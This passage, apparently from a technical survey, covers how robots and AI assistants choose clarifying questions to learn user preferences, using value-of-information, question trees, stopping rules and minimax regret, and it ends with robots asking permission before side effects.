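Pr(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) Pr(1) Pr(2)

Pr(2) has the same form as Pr(1), with the values swapped. The number δ sets how large a difference must be for the user to notice it. If δ = 0, the user never answers "about equal" and the model reduces to the ordinary logistic model.

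An answer of "about equal" can be valuable in itself. If the household robot offers a choice between A and D, users who care about the study or the hall have to guess, and the EVOI is 1.25. If these users can answer "about equal" and always do, the robot carries out M in response, and the EVOI rises to 2.25. With γ = δ = 1, the EVOI rises only from 1.24 to 1.59, because these users answer "about equal" only 46% of the time.

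A user who answers "I don't know" may not have understood the question, so a robot that treats this answer as "about equal" could learn something false. *CLARIFY* (2025) lets people skip unclear comparisons and learns to select pairs of clips that people can tell apart. With simulated users who skipped unclear questions, it learned better than earlier methods on most of the robot-control tasks tested.

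### Estimating how reliable a user is

The robot can also treat the user's reliability as unknown and learn it together with the reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for choices made by language models. It keeps a joint belief over preferences and the parameters that describe imperfect decisions, then averages over those parameters to infer the model's preferences. The same calculation works for a human user.

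If the user's error rate is constant, uncertainty about that rate makes no difference for a single question. A robot that thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 20% should treat one answer exactly as if the rate were 10%. Over several questions, contradictory answers make the higher rate more likely, and the robot can then give all the answers less weight.

With the logistic model, choices alone can't separate reliability from the strength of a preference, because doubling every reward and halving γ leaves all the answer probabilities the same. A user who often wavers between two plans may be careless or may have only a slight preference between them. To tell these apart, the robot needs a known reward scale or a comparison whose difference in value it already knows.

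Asking the same question twice gives a rough estimate of a constant error rate. If errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, the two answers will disagree 18% of the time. But someone who misunderstands the question will give the same wrong answer twice and look reliable, so rewording the question the second time is a better test.

The reliability of a user's answers can also vary between questions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes assuming lower reliability for comparisons in which a cognitive bias probably affected the answer, so that these comparisons have less influence on the learned reward.

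### Choosing whom to ask

If several people know what the robot should do, it can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Suppose the household robot can ask the owner, who answers wrongly 5% of the time, or a flatmate, who answers wrongly 20% of the time. The penalty for taking up their attention is 1 point for the owner and 0.1 for the flatmate. Asking "D or M?" then has a net value of 0.74 with the owner and 0.85 with the flatmate, so the flatmate is the better choice despite being less reliable, provided that both want the same thing.

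*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem over many steps. At each step, a program either acts or pays one of several "teachers" to compare two items. It plans ahead by simulating possible sequences of actions and answers. The teachers share the same preferences but differ in cost and reliability, which follows the logistic model.

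In one test, the program recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which types of paper are more relevant. One professor answers at random, one is barely better than random and one is almost perfect. Over 20 problems, the program collected more reward when it chose which professor to ask than when it asked one at random. It also collected more than programs that gathered answers for a fixed period and then stopped learning.

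Freedman and colleagues point out that a noisy teacher can be more informative than a perfect one. The perfect professor always prefers the more relevant paper, so the answers never show how much more relevant it is, but the noisy professor's error rate depends on the size of the difference. In their example, however, γ = 0.01, so the noisy professor picks the better type 50.75% of the time if the difference is 3 points and 50.25% if it is 1. It would take about 10,000 answers for the gap between these rates to equal one standard error, and each run had only 1,000 steps. A professor with γ = 0.5 would pick the better type 82% and 62% of the time, respectively, and a few dozen answers could distinguish these rates.

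The researchers also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial, with symptom surveys, antigen tests and PCR tests as the teachers. The method found the best vaccine using few expensive tests. A program that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial, but didn't learn which vaccine was best.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes an earlier, simpler method that greedily picks the most informative teacher for each randomly chosen question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of how developers train language models on people's judgements, describes newer work that selects the comparison and the annotator together. The survey warns that many methods assume each annotator is equally reliable on every subject.

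Some annotators may even tend to give the wrong answer. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates the rewards together with each crowdworker's reliability, which it scores from −1 to 1. A worker who scores near −1 is still useful because the program can reverse their answers, while one who scores near 0 provides almost no information. However, Freedman and colleagues warn that if reliability estimates are biased against people with a certain education or cultural background, the robot may stop asking those people at all.

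### Checks that can reveal a bad model

If a robot's model assumes that users never make mistakes, contradictory answers show that something is wrong. For example, if a user answers "tidy" and later says the leak matters most, Bayes' rule gives every candidate reward function zero probability. A model that allows for mistakes treats the contradiction as another one, so the robot has to check whether mistakes are more frequent than the model predicts.

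To check its model of the user, the robot can record the predicted probability of each answer before asking. With a 10% error rate, the household robot predicts that 70% of its users will choose M and 30% will choose D. If half of a large group choose D, its starting belief or its response model must be wrong. For a single user, it can leave a few answers out when learning the reward, then test whether the learned reward predicts them.

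*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) builds a similar check into learning from physical corrections, such as when a person pushes a robot's arm. The robot estimates how well its reward candidates explain the push. If none explains it well, the robot changes its belief only a little. In tests, this greatly reduced mistaken learning from irrelevant pushes without slowing learning from relevant ones.

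A later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), extends the check to demonstrations and describes its limits. A low score doesn't show whether the true reward is missing from the list or the model of the person is wrong. The check can also miss a bad model that explains the person's behaviour fairly well, because the remaining errors look like noise.

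The leak owner who always answers "tidy" would pass this test, since the room candidates explain those answers well. The robot could catch this mistake by describing its plan before it starts: "I will tidy the rooms and leave the leak alone."

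## Asking several questions and deciding when to stop

The best single question can be a poor first question. If the household robot may ask two questions with two answers each, the even split is a better start than "D or M?" (repair the leak or tidy all three rooms), because the second question can then always identify the true reward:

| First question | Expected value after one answer | Highest expected value after two |
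|---|---|---|
| D or M? | 5.25 | 5.5 |
| Kitchen or study, or hall or leak? | 4.5 | 6 |

This advantage depends on accurate answers. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, starting with the even split leads to 4.86 points and starting with "D or M?" leads to 4.84. In that case, after asking "D or M?", the robot does best to use its second question to ask it again and check the answer.

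### Trees of questions

If each question can depend on the previous answers, a plan for asking them is a tree. Cohn, Singh and Durfee studied which kinds of question this tree needs. They found that asking the user to choose between policies is enough for a single question but not always enough for two. In their counterexample, the user might rank four policies in any of the 24 possible orders. Each choice between two policies rules out only one of them, so after two choices at least two policies could still be the best.

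The remedy is a *policy-set question*, in which the robot asks the user which of k sets of policies contains their favourite. With two sets per question, two questions are enough to find the best of four policies, because each rules out half of those remaining. Finding the best of eight takes three set questions, or seven choices between single policies.

Cohn, Singh and Durfee prove that policy-set questions are always enough. The proof has three steps:

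1. A tree of n questions with k answers each has kⁿ paths. If we treat each path as one answer, the tree becomes a single question with kⁿ answers.
2. By the single-question theorem, no question with kⁿ answers is worth more than the best choice between kⁿ policies.
3. The robot can turn that choice back into a tree. It divides the kⁿ policies into k equal sets and asks which set contains the user's favourite. It then divides that set in the same way, and after n answers one policy is left.

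In the household example, the best four-plan question to ask offers A, B, C and D. The robot can first ask whether the user's favourite is in {A, B} or {C, D}, which is the even split, and then offer the two plans in the chosen set.

Choices between single plans can match this only by relying on how users break ties. For example, plans A and M are both worthless to a user with a leak. If users always break ties by picking the first option, this user picks A when offered A or M, and the question splits the candidates evenly. If users break ties at random, no tree of two choices between single plans is worth more than 5.5.

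The robot can also use this reduction to choose its questions, by building the large question greedily and then turning it into a tree. With 100 policies and two binary questions, checking every set of four policies takes on the order of 400 million Bayesian updates, while the greedy method takes about 1,600. The greedy guarantees for four options apply to the tree, so it has at least 68% of the best EUS (if no values are negative) and at least 58% of the best EVOI.

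For the household robot, the greedy method picks E, D, M and A, which are worth 5.5 together. No user would pick E from this set. If the robot replaces E with B and then applies the operator T, which changes M to C, the value rises to 6.

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of questions. Ten binary questions correspond to one choice among 1,024 policies, and the user would have to compare two sets of 512 to answer the first. However, the robot never needs more policies than it has reward candidates, because one policy per candidate is enough to give every user their best plan.

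Cohn, Singh and Durfee acknowledge that people would find policy-set questions hard to answer unless the sets matched familiar categories. Their proof helps a little because it works for any division into equal sets, so the robot can look for one that is easy to describe, such as the one in "kitchen or study, or hall or leak?"

### When choosing one question at a time works well

Most systems choose each question as if it were the last, rather than planning a tree of questions. Zhang and colleagues tried this with projected trajectory questions in 2017. They report, without giving figures, that their method still did best when the robot could ask a few questions. As the number of binary questions approached log₂ of the number of candidates, it became better to rule out about half of the remaining candidates each time, which Expected Belief Change roughly does. The household example has four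 candidates, so it reaches this point at two questions (log₂ 4 = 2). When the robot could ask almost as many questions as there were candidates, every method except random questioning found the true reward.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) proves that greedy questioning works well when the score has two properties. A score is *adaptive monotone* if the expected gain from another question is never negative, whatever the answers so far. It is *adaptive submodular* if the expected gain from any particular question never rises as more answers come in. When a score has both properties, a robot that always asks the question with the largest expected gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected score of the best tree of the same depth. If it asks twice as many questions as that tree, it achieves at least 86%.

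If users make no mistakes, the total volume removed is one score that qualifies, and it favours the even split as the household robot's first question. If the robot's belief is inaccurate, but the probability it assigns to every possible set of answers is within 20% of the correct one, the robot is still guaranteed at least 49% of the best score.

The greedy guarantee doesn't apply to EVOI, because the answer to one question can make the next question more valuable. Suppose the robot's second question is "Kitchen or hall, or study or leak?" Asked first, this question would have an EVOI of 1.25. Asked after the even split, it has an EVOI of 1 if the user answered "kitchen or study" and 2 if the user answered "hall or leak", for an average of 1.5.

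A robot can instead maximise a substitute score that does qualify. *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017), which is about interactive troubleshooting, uses one called EC². It links every pair of candidates that call for different decisions, and favours questions that separate the most probable pairs. It ignores differences that wouldn't affect the decision, but doesn't account for how bad a wrong decision would be. The paper notes that when answers are noisy, the program has to update the candidates' probabilities because it can't eliminate any of them.

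### Questions that are valuable only together

Two questions can even have zero EVOI individually but be very valuable as a pair. Suppose the robot is cooking dinner, and the user wants either meat or fish, and either a spicy or a mild sauce. All four combinations are equally likely. The right dinner is worth 10 points and a wrong one is worth nothing, but the robot can also make a salad, which is worth 6 points whatever the user prefers.

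If the robot asks nothing, it makes the salad, since a guessed dinner is worth only 2.5 points. If it asks "Meat or fish?", it still has to guess the sauce, so a dinner is worth 5 and it makes the salad anyway. The question therefore has an EVOI of zero, and so does "Spicy or mild?" But with both answers, the robot could cook the right dinner for 10 points, 4 more than the salad. If each question subtracts half a point, a robot that looks only one question ahead never asks anything and ends up 3 points worse off than if it had asked both.

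In a larger example from Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, the user likes two neighbouring outcomes in a ring of six, and the program doesn't know which two. It can choose a gamble between any two neighbouring outcomes, or a safe option worth about 0.75. If the program learns one outcome the user likes, two pairs remain possible. The best gamble is then worth about 0.725, so the program still chooses the safe option. Identifying the pair would take at most three accurate answers and would raise the value to about 0.95.

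Krause and Guestrin (2014) show in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that this problem arises even in very simple probability models, because changing a decision may take several observations. They give efficient algorithms for finding the best observations when the unknown quantities form a chain, such as hourly temperatures. For models with slightly more complicated branching, they prove that finding the best observations is NP^PP-hard, which researchers believe is much harder than NP-complete.

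Looking two questions ahead would solve the dinner problem, but it would fail if the robot also had to ask about a third detail, because a dinner based on two answers would then still be worth only 5.

### Planning the whole conversation

Boutilier treats the conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem in which the agent can't see the state directly. Here the hidden state is the user's reward function, which stays the same throughout. At each step, the agent either asks a question or makes a final decision, which ends the conversation. Each question carries a penalty, and the answer changes the agent's belief about the reward function.

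Let W(ψ) be the highest value the robot can expect from belief ψ, after subtracting the cost of its questions. If we leave out discounting,

W(ψ) = max { max V(π, r̄), max [ Σ Pr(j) W(ψⱼ) − c(q) ] }

The first inner maximum is over policies and gives the value of acting now. The second is over questions, where c(q) is the cost of question q and ψⱼ is the belief after answer j. The only difference from the formula for a question's EPU is that W(ψⱼ) replaces the value of the best plan, because the robot may now ask again.

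Suppose the household robot loses half a point for each question it asks. If it starts with the even split, it benefits from asking a second question whatever the answer, and its total is 6 − 1 = 5 points. If it starts with "D or M?" and then asks the best follow-up questions, it can expect 4.875. A robot that looks only one question ahead starts with "D or M?", stops after either answer and can expect 4.75.

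We can do this calculation by hand for four candidates, but a continuous range of reward functions allows infinitely many beliefs, so the program has to approximate W. In 2002, Boutilier's program took about 3.3 hours to prepare for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. It could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because its approximation was too rough.

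### Acting while an answer is pending

So far, we have assumed that the robot receives each answer immediately. If the user is busy, the robot has to decide what to do while it waits. This affects which question it should ask, because there's no point in asking about something it will have finished before the answer arrives.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh choose the question q and the waiting policy π together. The value of a pair is

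U(q, π) = R(π) + Σ Pr(s′) Σ Pr(j) V*(s′, ψⱼ) − c(q)

Here R(π) is the reward the robot expects to collect while waiting, and s′ is the state it is in when the answer arrives. V*(s′, ψⱼ) is the value of the best plan from that state under the new belief. For each question, the robot solves a planning problem that ends when the answer arrives, with V* as the final reward. It then picks the best pair of question and plan. This method still ignores later questions.

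They tested it on a simulated agent that configures a machine with three components, each of which can be one of three types. The agent doesn't know which types the user prefers, loses 0.2 points per step and can't change a component once it has chosen a type. It may ask one question, and the answer takes two steps.

The joint method did best, asking about a component it was unsure of and configuring the others while it waited. An agent that always waited for the answer did worst, even worse than one that never asked, because the delay outweighed the benefit of the answer. An agent that carried on with its original plan while waiting came in between. It sometimes had to ask a less useful question because it would already have configured the component it most needed to know about.

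The joint method had to consider 382 possible beliefs after an answer. Grouping similar beliefs into 20 clusters performed almost as well with about 30% of the computation.

### Asking in the middle of a task

A robot may also ask for help once it is already at work. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, study an agent that can stop at any step and ask an expert which action to take. The agent may be uncertain about how the world works as well as about the reward. If only the reward is uncertain, their rule is to calculate the expected loss, or *Bayes risk*, of each action:

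risk(a) = Σ ψ(r) [ max Q(a′, r) − Q(a, r) ]

Q(a, r) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards under reward r, and the maximum is over all actions a′. The agent asks a question if the least risky action has an expected loss greater than the penalty for asking. Otherwise it takes that action.

An agent following this rule doesn't ask until its uncertainty affects what to do next. If every reward candidate calls for the household robot to start by leaving its charging dock, the risk of doing so is zero and the robot leaves without asking. But the calculation assumes the robot will know the true reward by the next step. If the user is about to leave the house, the robot may miss its last chance to ask.

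The rule also assumes that the answer removes all of the risk, which is reasonable if an expert can name the right action but too optimistic for a question with only a few possible answers. If we treat each household plan as a single action, the least risky is E, with an expected loss of 2.75. Under the rule, the robot would therefore ask a question even if asking deducted 2.5 points from its reward. But asking "D or M?" raises its expected reward by only 2 points before the deduction, so the robot would lose half a point on average.

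Doshi-Velez and colleagues also limit the agent's total loss. If no action loses more than ξ, the cost of asking, the total discounted loss is at most ξ/(1 − γ), or 20ξ for a discount factor of 0.95. However, the agent estimates its risks from a sample of models, so it may sometimes take a much worse action. If this happens with probability δ at each step, the guarantee becomes

V ≥ η (V* − ξ/(1 − γ)) + (1 − η) Rmin/(1 − γ)

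where η = (1 − δ)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), V* is the best possible value and Rmin is the lowest reward for a step. The last term covers the possibility that one bad action traps the agent in the worst state forever. With γ = 0.95 and a 1% chance of a bad action at each step, this worst case has a weight of about 17%. Most tasks have no such trap, so the agent should usually do much better.

### When asking is one action among others

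In an *assistance game*, the user and the robot both act, and they share a reward function that only the user knows. The robot can learn about this function from anything the user does. If the robot has a fixed model of how the user behaves, the game becomes a POMDP. The robot then doesn't need a separate rule for asking, because a question is just another action whose value depends on what happens next.

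Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with about ten possible rewards. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackles a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards, in which an assistant helps a Minecraft player build a house without having seen the design. A neural network predicts the design and the player's next actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

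With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. It also learned from corrections. After it built some walls too high, a player removed one extra block and the assistant removed the rest. It couldn't ask questions in words, but Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the same approach could train chat assistants to ask for clarification.

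*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies value-of-information reasoning to assistants based on language models. Its method, REVOIR, estimates the value of acting now and the value of asking a question before acting. The assistant asks only if asking first has the higher value after subtracting a penalty for asking. On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

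REVOIR also allows for users who correct the assistant after it acts. Suppose the household robot's user is at home and would interrupt it if it ignored a leak. The robot could start on M without asking, and a quarter of the time it would have to switch to D. If asking always takes half a point off the reward, acting first is better as long as a correction takes off less than 2 points, because the robot needs one only a quarter of the time. This works only if the robot can still repair the leak in time. When corrections carried a small penalty in the researchers' question-answering tests, REVOIR often answered first.

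A user who knows that the robot is learning may act differently to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should infer from an action therefore depends on the user's whole strategy, including what the user would have done under other rewards. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies users whose preferences may change from one round to the next. Old answers may then no longer be true, so the robot can't assume that it will eventually be able to stop asking.

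### When to stop asking

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, such as two questions per task. This makes sense if the user will tolerate two questions but no more. But a robot with a fixed budget may use up its questions when it already knows what to do, or run out when a lot is still at stake. Krause and Guestrin distinguish such budgets from penalties, which reduce the reward with each question.

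Another common rule is to ask until the robot is sure enough of what the user wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this ignores how much the remaining uncertainty matters. The household example shows the problem:

| What the user has answered | Uncertainty left (bits) | EVOI of the best two-answer question | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 2.75 |
| "Tidy" | 1.58 | 0.33 | 1 |
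| "Repair" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Kitchen or study" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Hall or leak" | 1 | 2 | 2 |

After "tidy", the robot is more uncertain than after "hall or leak", but it has much less to gain from another question.

The last two columns of the table correspond to two better stopping rules. Under the first, the robot stops when no question has an EVOI above its cost. Under the second, it stops when the expected regret, the average gap between its best plan and what it could achieve with full knowledge, falls below some limit. The robot can stop too early under the EVOI rule, and it can keep asking questions that aren't worth asking under the regret rule.

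Comparing EVOI and expected regret with the cost of asking is often enough to decide whether the robot should ask or stop. If some question has an EVOI above its cost, the robot should ask something, because asking that question and then acting is better than acting now. If the expected regret is below the cost of the least costly question, the robot should stop, because no series of questions could be worth more than it costs. The robot needs to look further ahead only if neither condition holds.

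Suppose the robot loses half a point for each question it asks, and the user has answered "tidy". The best next question has an EVOI of 0.33, but the expected regret is 1, so neither condition holds. The robot could ask "Is it the kitchen?" and, if the answer is "no", "Is it the study?" It would then know which room to clean, and cleaning that room is worth 1 point more than M. This takes 1.67 questions on average, so the robot loses 0.83 points by asking them. The net gain is 0.17 points, so it should keep asking.

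## Choosing questions by worst-case regret when there are no probabilities

A robot that has just arrived in a home may know only a set of possible reward functions for its user, for example because someone has given upper and lower bounds for each reward. Without data to estimate how likely each function is, it can't calculate an expected value or an EVOI. It can instead choose the plan and the question that limit how bad the outcome could be.

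The usual measure is a policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible value. If R is the set of possible reward functions, then

regret(π, r) = max V(π′, r) − V(π, r)

MR(π, R) = max regret(π, r)

MMR(R) = min MR(π, R)

The maximum in the first line is over all policies π′, the maximum in the second is over the rewards in R, and the minimum in the third is over all policies π. MR is the policy's *maximum regret*. The policy with the lowest maximum regret is the *minimax-regret* policy. Here are the regrets of the household plans:

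| Plan | r1 (kitchen) | r2 (study) | r3 (hall) | r4 (leak) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (B and C are similar) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| M: tidy all three rooms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| D: repair the leak | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| E: mop the leak and tidy a little | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The minimax-regret plan is D, which no other plan can beat by more than 4 points, whatever the user wants. A robot that thinks the four candidates equally likely chooses E instead. If the robot may choose at random, it can reduce its worst-case expected regret to about 2.86 by carrying out D with probability 3/7 and E with probability 4/7.

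An older rule, *maximin*, picks the plan with the highest value in the worst case. In this example it picks E, which is always worth at least 2. Suppose there were a fifth candidate, a user who hates having the robot around and values every plan at −10. All six plans would then have the same worst case, and maximin couldn't choose between them. Adding this candidate wouldn't affect a choice based on regret, because every plan has zero regret under it.

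A question's score is the maximum regret that remains after the least helpful answer:

WR(q) = max MMR(Rⱼ)

where Rⱼ is the set of rewards that fit answer j. If the robot asks "D or M?", it carries out D after "repair", with no regret, and M after "tidy", with a regret of at most 1. The question therefore lowers the worst-case regret from 4 to 1. If the robot asks "Kitchen or study, or hall or leak?", an answer of "hall or leak" leaves D as the safest plan, with a regret of 4 if the user cares about the hall. By this measure the even split achieves nothing, although its EVOI is 1.25.

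### Finding the minimax-regret policy in an MDP

Regan and Boutilier presented a method for MDPs in 2009. They describe the robot's knowledge by linear constraints on the rewards, such as upper and lower bounds, so R contains infinitely many reward functions. The method is like a game against an opponent who sees the robot's policy and then picks the reward that makes it look worst:

1. Find the policy with the lowest maximum regret against a short list of rewards.
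2. Find the reward in R that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is higher than the maximum found in step 1, add the reward to the list and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose the household robot starts with only r1 on its list. It picks A, and the opponent replies with r4, under which A has a regret of 12. With r1 and r4 on the list, the robot picks D, whose maximum regret across the two is 4. The opponent can't find a reward function that gives D a higher regret, so the search stops without adding r2 or r3.

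The first step is a linear program, which uses the same occupancy counts x(s, a) and constraints as ordinary planning:

minimise δ

subject to δ ≥ max V(π′, r) − Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) for every reward r on the list

The second step is much harder, because the opponent chooses a reward and the best policy for it at the same time. Regan and Boutilier wrote it as a mixed integer program with a binary variable for each state-action pair, which they could solve only for small MDPs. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. Letting the binary variables take fractional values makes the second step much faster, and the computed minimax regret is off by well under 10% on average. But the result is then only a lower bound, so the true regret may be higher than the robot calculates.

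### Asking about one reward at a time

Regan and Boutilier's robot asks questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is halfway between the current bounds. Either answer halves the range for that reward. To choose which reward to ask about, they use the *current-solution* heuristic, which picks the state and action with the highest value of

max{ x(s, a), y(s, a) } × Δ(s, a)

Here Δ(s, a) is the gap between the upper and lower bounds, x comes from the minimax-regret policy, and y comes from the opponent's policy. If one of these policies makes an average of 1.25 passes with the mop, and the bounds on the reward for a pass are 2 points apart, the score is 2.5. An action whose reward bounds are 10 points apart scores zero if neither policy takes it, since learning its reward is unlikely to change the maximum regret.

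The researchers tested this on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. The robot found a policy with zero maximum regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, but needed the remaining questions to prove it. At the end, the gaps still added up to 68% of their original total. A simpler rule, which always asks about the largest gap, reduced the total to 16% but lowered the regret more slowly.

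In a larger test, a program had to divide computing resources between two servers. The problem had 900 state-action pairs, and a server could need a lot of computation to find the reward for just one. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs. When the program used maximin instead, its questions covered 68% of them.

These results show that a robot can find an optimal policy without learning most of the reward function. But a household user would be unlikely to answer 100 questions about points, and the simulated users never gave a wrong answer.

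### Using only the policies that could be best

The opponent always replies with a policy that is optimal for some reward in R. Regan and Boutilier (2010) call such policies *nondominated* in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*. If the robot has a list of them, it can replace the integer program with one small linear program per policy. Each linear program finds the reward that gives its policy the greatest advantage over the robot's own. In tests on very small MDPs, this took about a tenth as long as the integer program.

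Their algorithm builds the list by taking a policy already on it and changing the action in one state. It then looks for a reward under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds the optimal policy for that reward. The researchers prove that the list is complete when no such change helps.

The length of the list depends mostly on the number of unknown reward parameters. MDPs with 64 states had on average 2 nondominated policies with two parameters, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. A partial list may be enough, because if the best policy on it is always within ε of the optimal value, the robot's maximum regret is within 2ε of the lowest possible. With 256 states and six parameters, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took almost two hours, but the robot can do this before it meets the user. Between questions,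 it then needs less than half a second to compute the regret.

Each answer also makes R smaller, so some policies on the list can no longer be optimal. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier replace these policies with new ones while the user is thinking. They tested this on a simulated system that uses prompts to guide a person with dementia through a task such as handwashing. A caregiver answers questions about 12 reward parameters, for instance how bad it is to interrupt the person with a strong prompt. The system cut its limit on the regret to 20% of the starting level after about 12 questions and found the optimal policy after about 60. With a fixed list, it needed almost 35 questions to reach 20%, and it stalled at about 18%.

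*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies minimax regret to sets of MDPs that may differ in their transition probabilities and starting states as well as their rewards.

### The best set to recommend under worst-case regret

Viappiani and Boutilier proved a regret version of their theorem that the best set to recommend is also a best question. They define the *setwise maximum regret* of a set S as

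SMR(S) = max [ max V(π′, r) − max V(π, r) ]

where the outer maximum is over the rewards in R and the last one is over the policies in S. This is the most that a user could lose by having to pick from the set. For M and D, it is 1.

The proof follows the Bayesian one, with WR and SMR in place of EPU and EUS. A set's WR is never higher than its SMR. If each option is replaced with the minimax-regret policy for the users who would pick it, the new set's SMR is no higher than the original set's WR. The set with the lowest SMR is therefore also the question with the lowest WR, and its SMR and WR are equal.

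| Plans offered | SMR | WR |
|---|---|---|
| M and D | 1 | 1 |
| E and D | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 4 | 4 |
| M and E | 5 | 1 |

As in the Bayesian version, a good question can be a poor recommendation. The safest single option may also be a poor one to include in a question. In Viappiani and Boutilier's example with five products, the minimax-regret product has a maximum regret of 0.5 and isn't any customer's favourite. Every pair that includes it has an SMR of at least 0.45, while the best pair has an SMR of 0.07.

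The greedy guarantee doesn't hold for the regret version, because SMR doesn't have diminishing returns. If the household robot offers A and D, adding C leaves the SMR at 4, since a user who cares about the study still finds nothing useful, but adding C to A, B and D lowers the SMR from 4 to 0.

Viappiani and Boutilier instead suggest a method they call the *chain of adversaries*, which starts with the minimax-regret option and repeatedly adds the opponent's best reply to the set so far. The household robot would start with D and might add A, but "A or D?" leaves the worst-case regret at 4. Query iteration can fix this by replacing each option with the safest plan after that answer. Users who care about the study or the hall might give either answer, so the robot has to allow for three candidates after each. The safest plan is M after "A" and D after "D", so one round changes the pair to M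 and D.

The regret version also requires accurate answers, because a set of possible rewards cannot naturally represent an answer that is probably right. Viappiani and Boutilier call this the main limitation of the regret approach.

### Asking permission for side effects

A worst-case approach is most attractive when a mistake could be serious. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies it to a robot that knows its task but not what it is allowed to disturb while doing it. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change (such as its own position), those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It treats the uncertain features as forbidden until the user gives permission to change them. In the linear program for planning, this means setting x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a forbidden or uncertain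 feature has changed.

In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet and makes it dirty. The other routes go through a closed door, and two of them involve moving a box. Suppose the routes have these values, and the robot may ask about two features:

| Route | Features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1, door | 8 |
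| Past box 2 | Box 2, door | 7 |
| Around both boxes | Door | 5 |
| Long detour | None | 2 |

The robot first works out which features are worth asking about. It plans the best route assuming it may change everything. That route crosses the carpet, so the robot puts the carpet on its list. It then plans again with the carpet forbidden, which adds box 1 and the door, and continues with other combinations of the listed features until no new ones appear. A third box and another door never appear, because no optimal route would disturb them. The robot can skip many combinations, because if the best route with the carpet forbidden doesn't touch box 2, it is still the best when box 2 is forbidden too. Zhang and colleagues report that this rule removes 11 of the 16 combinations in their example.

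The robot then compares questions by their maximum regret. A question's regret is how much better the robot might have done by asking about a different pair of features. To maximize it, the opponent picks a route that changes at most two uncertain features and supposes that the user would permit only those changes. If the robot asks about the carpet and the door, the worst case is the route past box 1. The robot learns that it may open the door, but not that it may move the box, so it gets 5 instead of 8, a regret of 3. Asking about box 1 and the door has a maximum regret of 8, because the user might have permitted only the carpet.

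Two theorems shorten this search:

- If the opponent's best reply to one question is a certain route, any other question that covers no additional features of that route has at least as much regret. For example, the best reply to "box 1 and the door?" is the carpet route, so the robot can discard every other question that leaves out the carpet.
- The robot can start with a few features and add only those that the opponent's replies change. Once the replies to all questions about these features stay within the group, one of those questions is the best overall. Starting with the carpet and box 1, the robot adds the door and never has to consider box 2.

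The researchers ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, any of which the user might want to keep clean. The algorithm found the minimax-regret question every time, and its computing time grew much more slowly than a brute-force search's as the number of features per question increased. The chain of adversaries did almost as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant carpets, where it had the most opportunity to choose badly. The algorithm also had lower expected regret than the chain when simulated users gave permission at random, unless they almost always or almost never agreed.

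An approximate search may lead the robot to a less useful question, but it can't make the robot unsafe, because the final plan still changes only what the user has allowed. That safety depends on the robot having a complete list of features, since it can't ask about something missing from its model, such as a cat.

### Finding any safe plan

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has a safe plan, such as the long detour, and wants a better one. The robot that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2020 starts without a safe plan, so it asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. It does use probabilities, to keep the average number of questions low.

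Suppose there are two routes through the same door, and one also crosses a carpet while the other moves a box. The robot can prove that no safe plan exists by finding a forbidden feature on every route. To prove that one does exist, it looks at each minimal group of features that would block every route if they were all forbidden. Here the groups are the door alone, and the carpet together with the box. If the user permits at least one feature in every group, some route must be open.

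The robot scores a feature by its expected progress towards both proofs:

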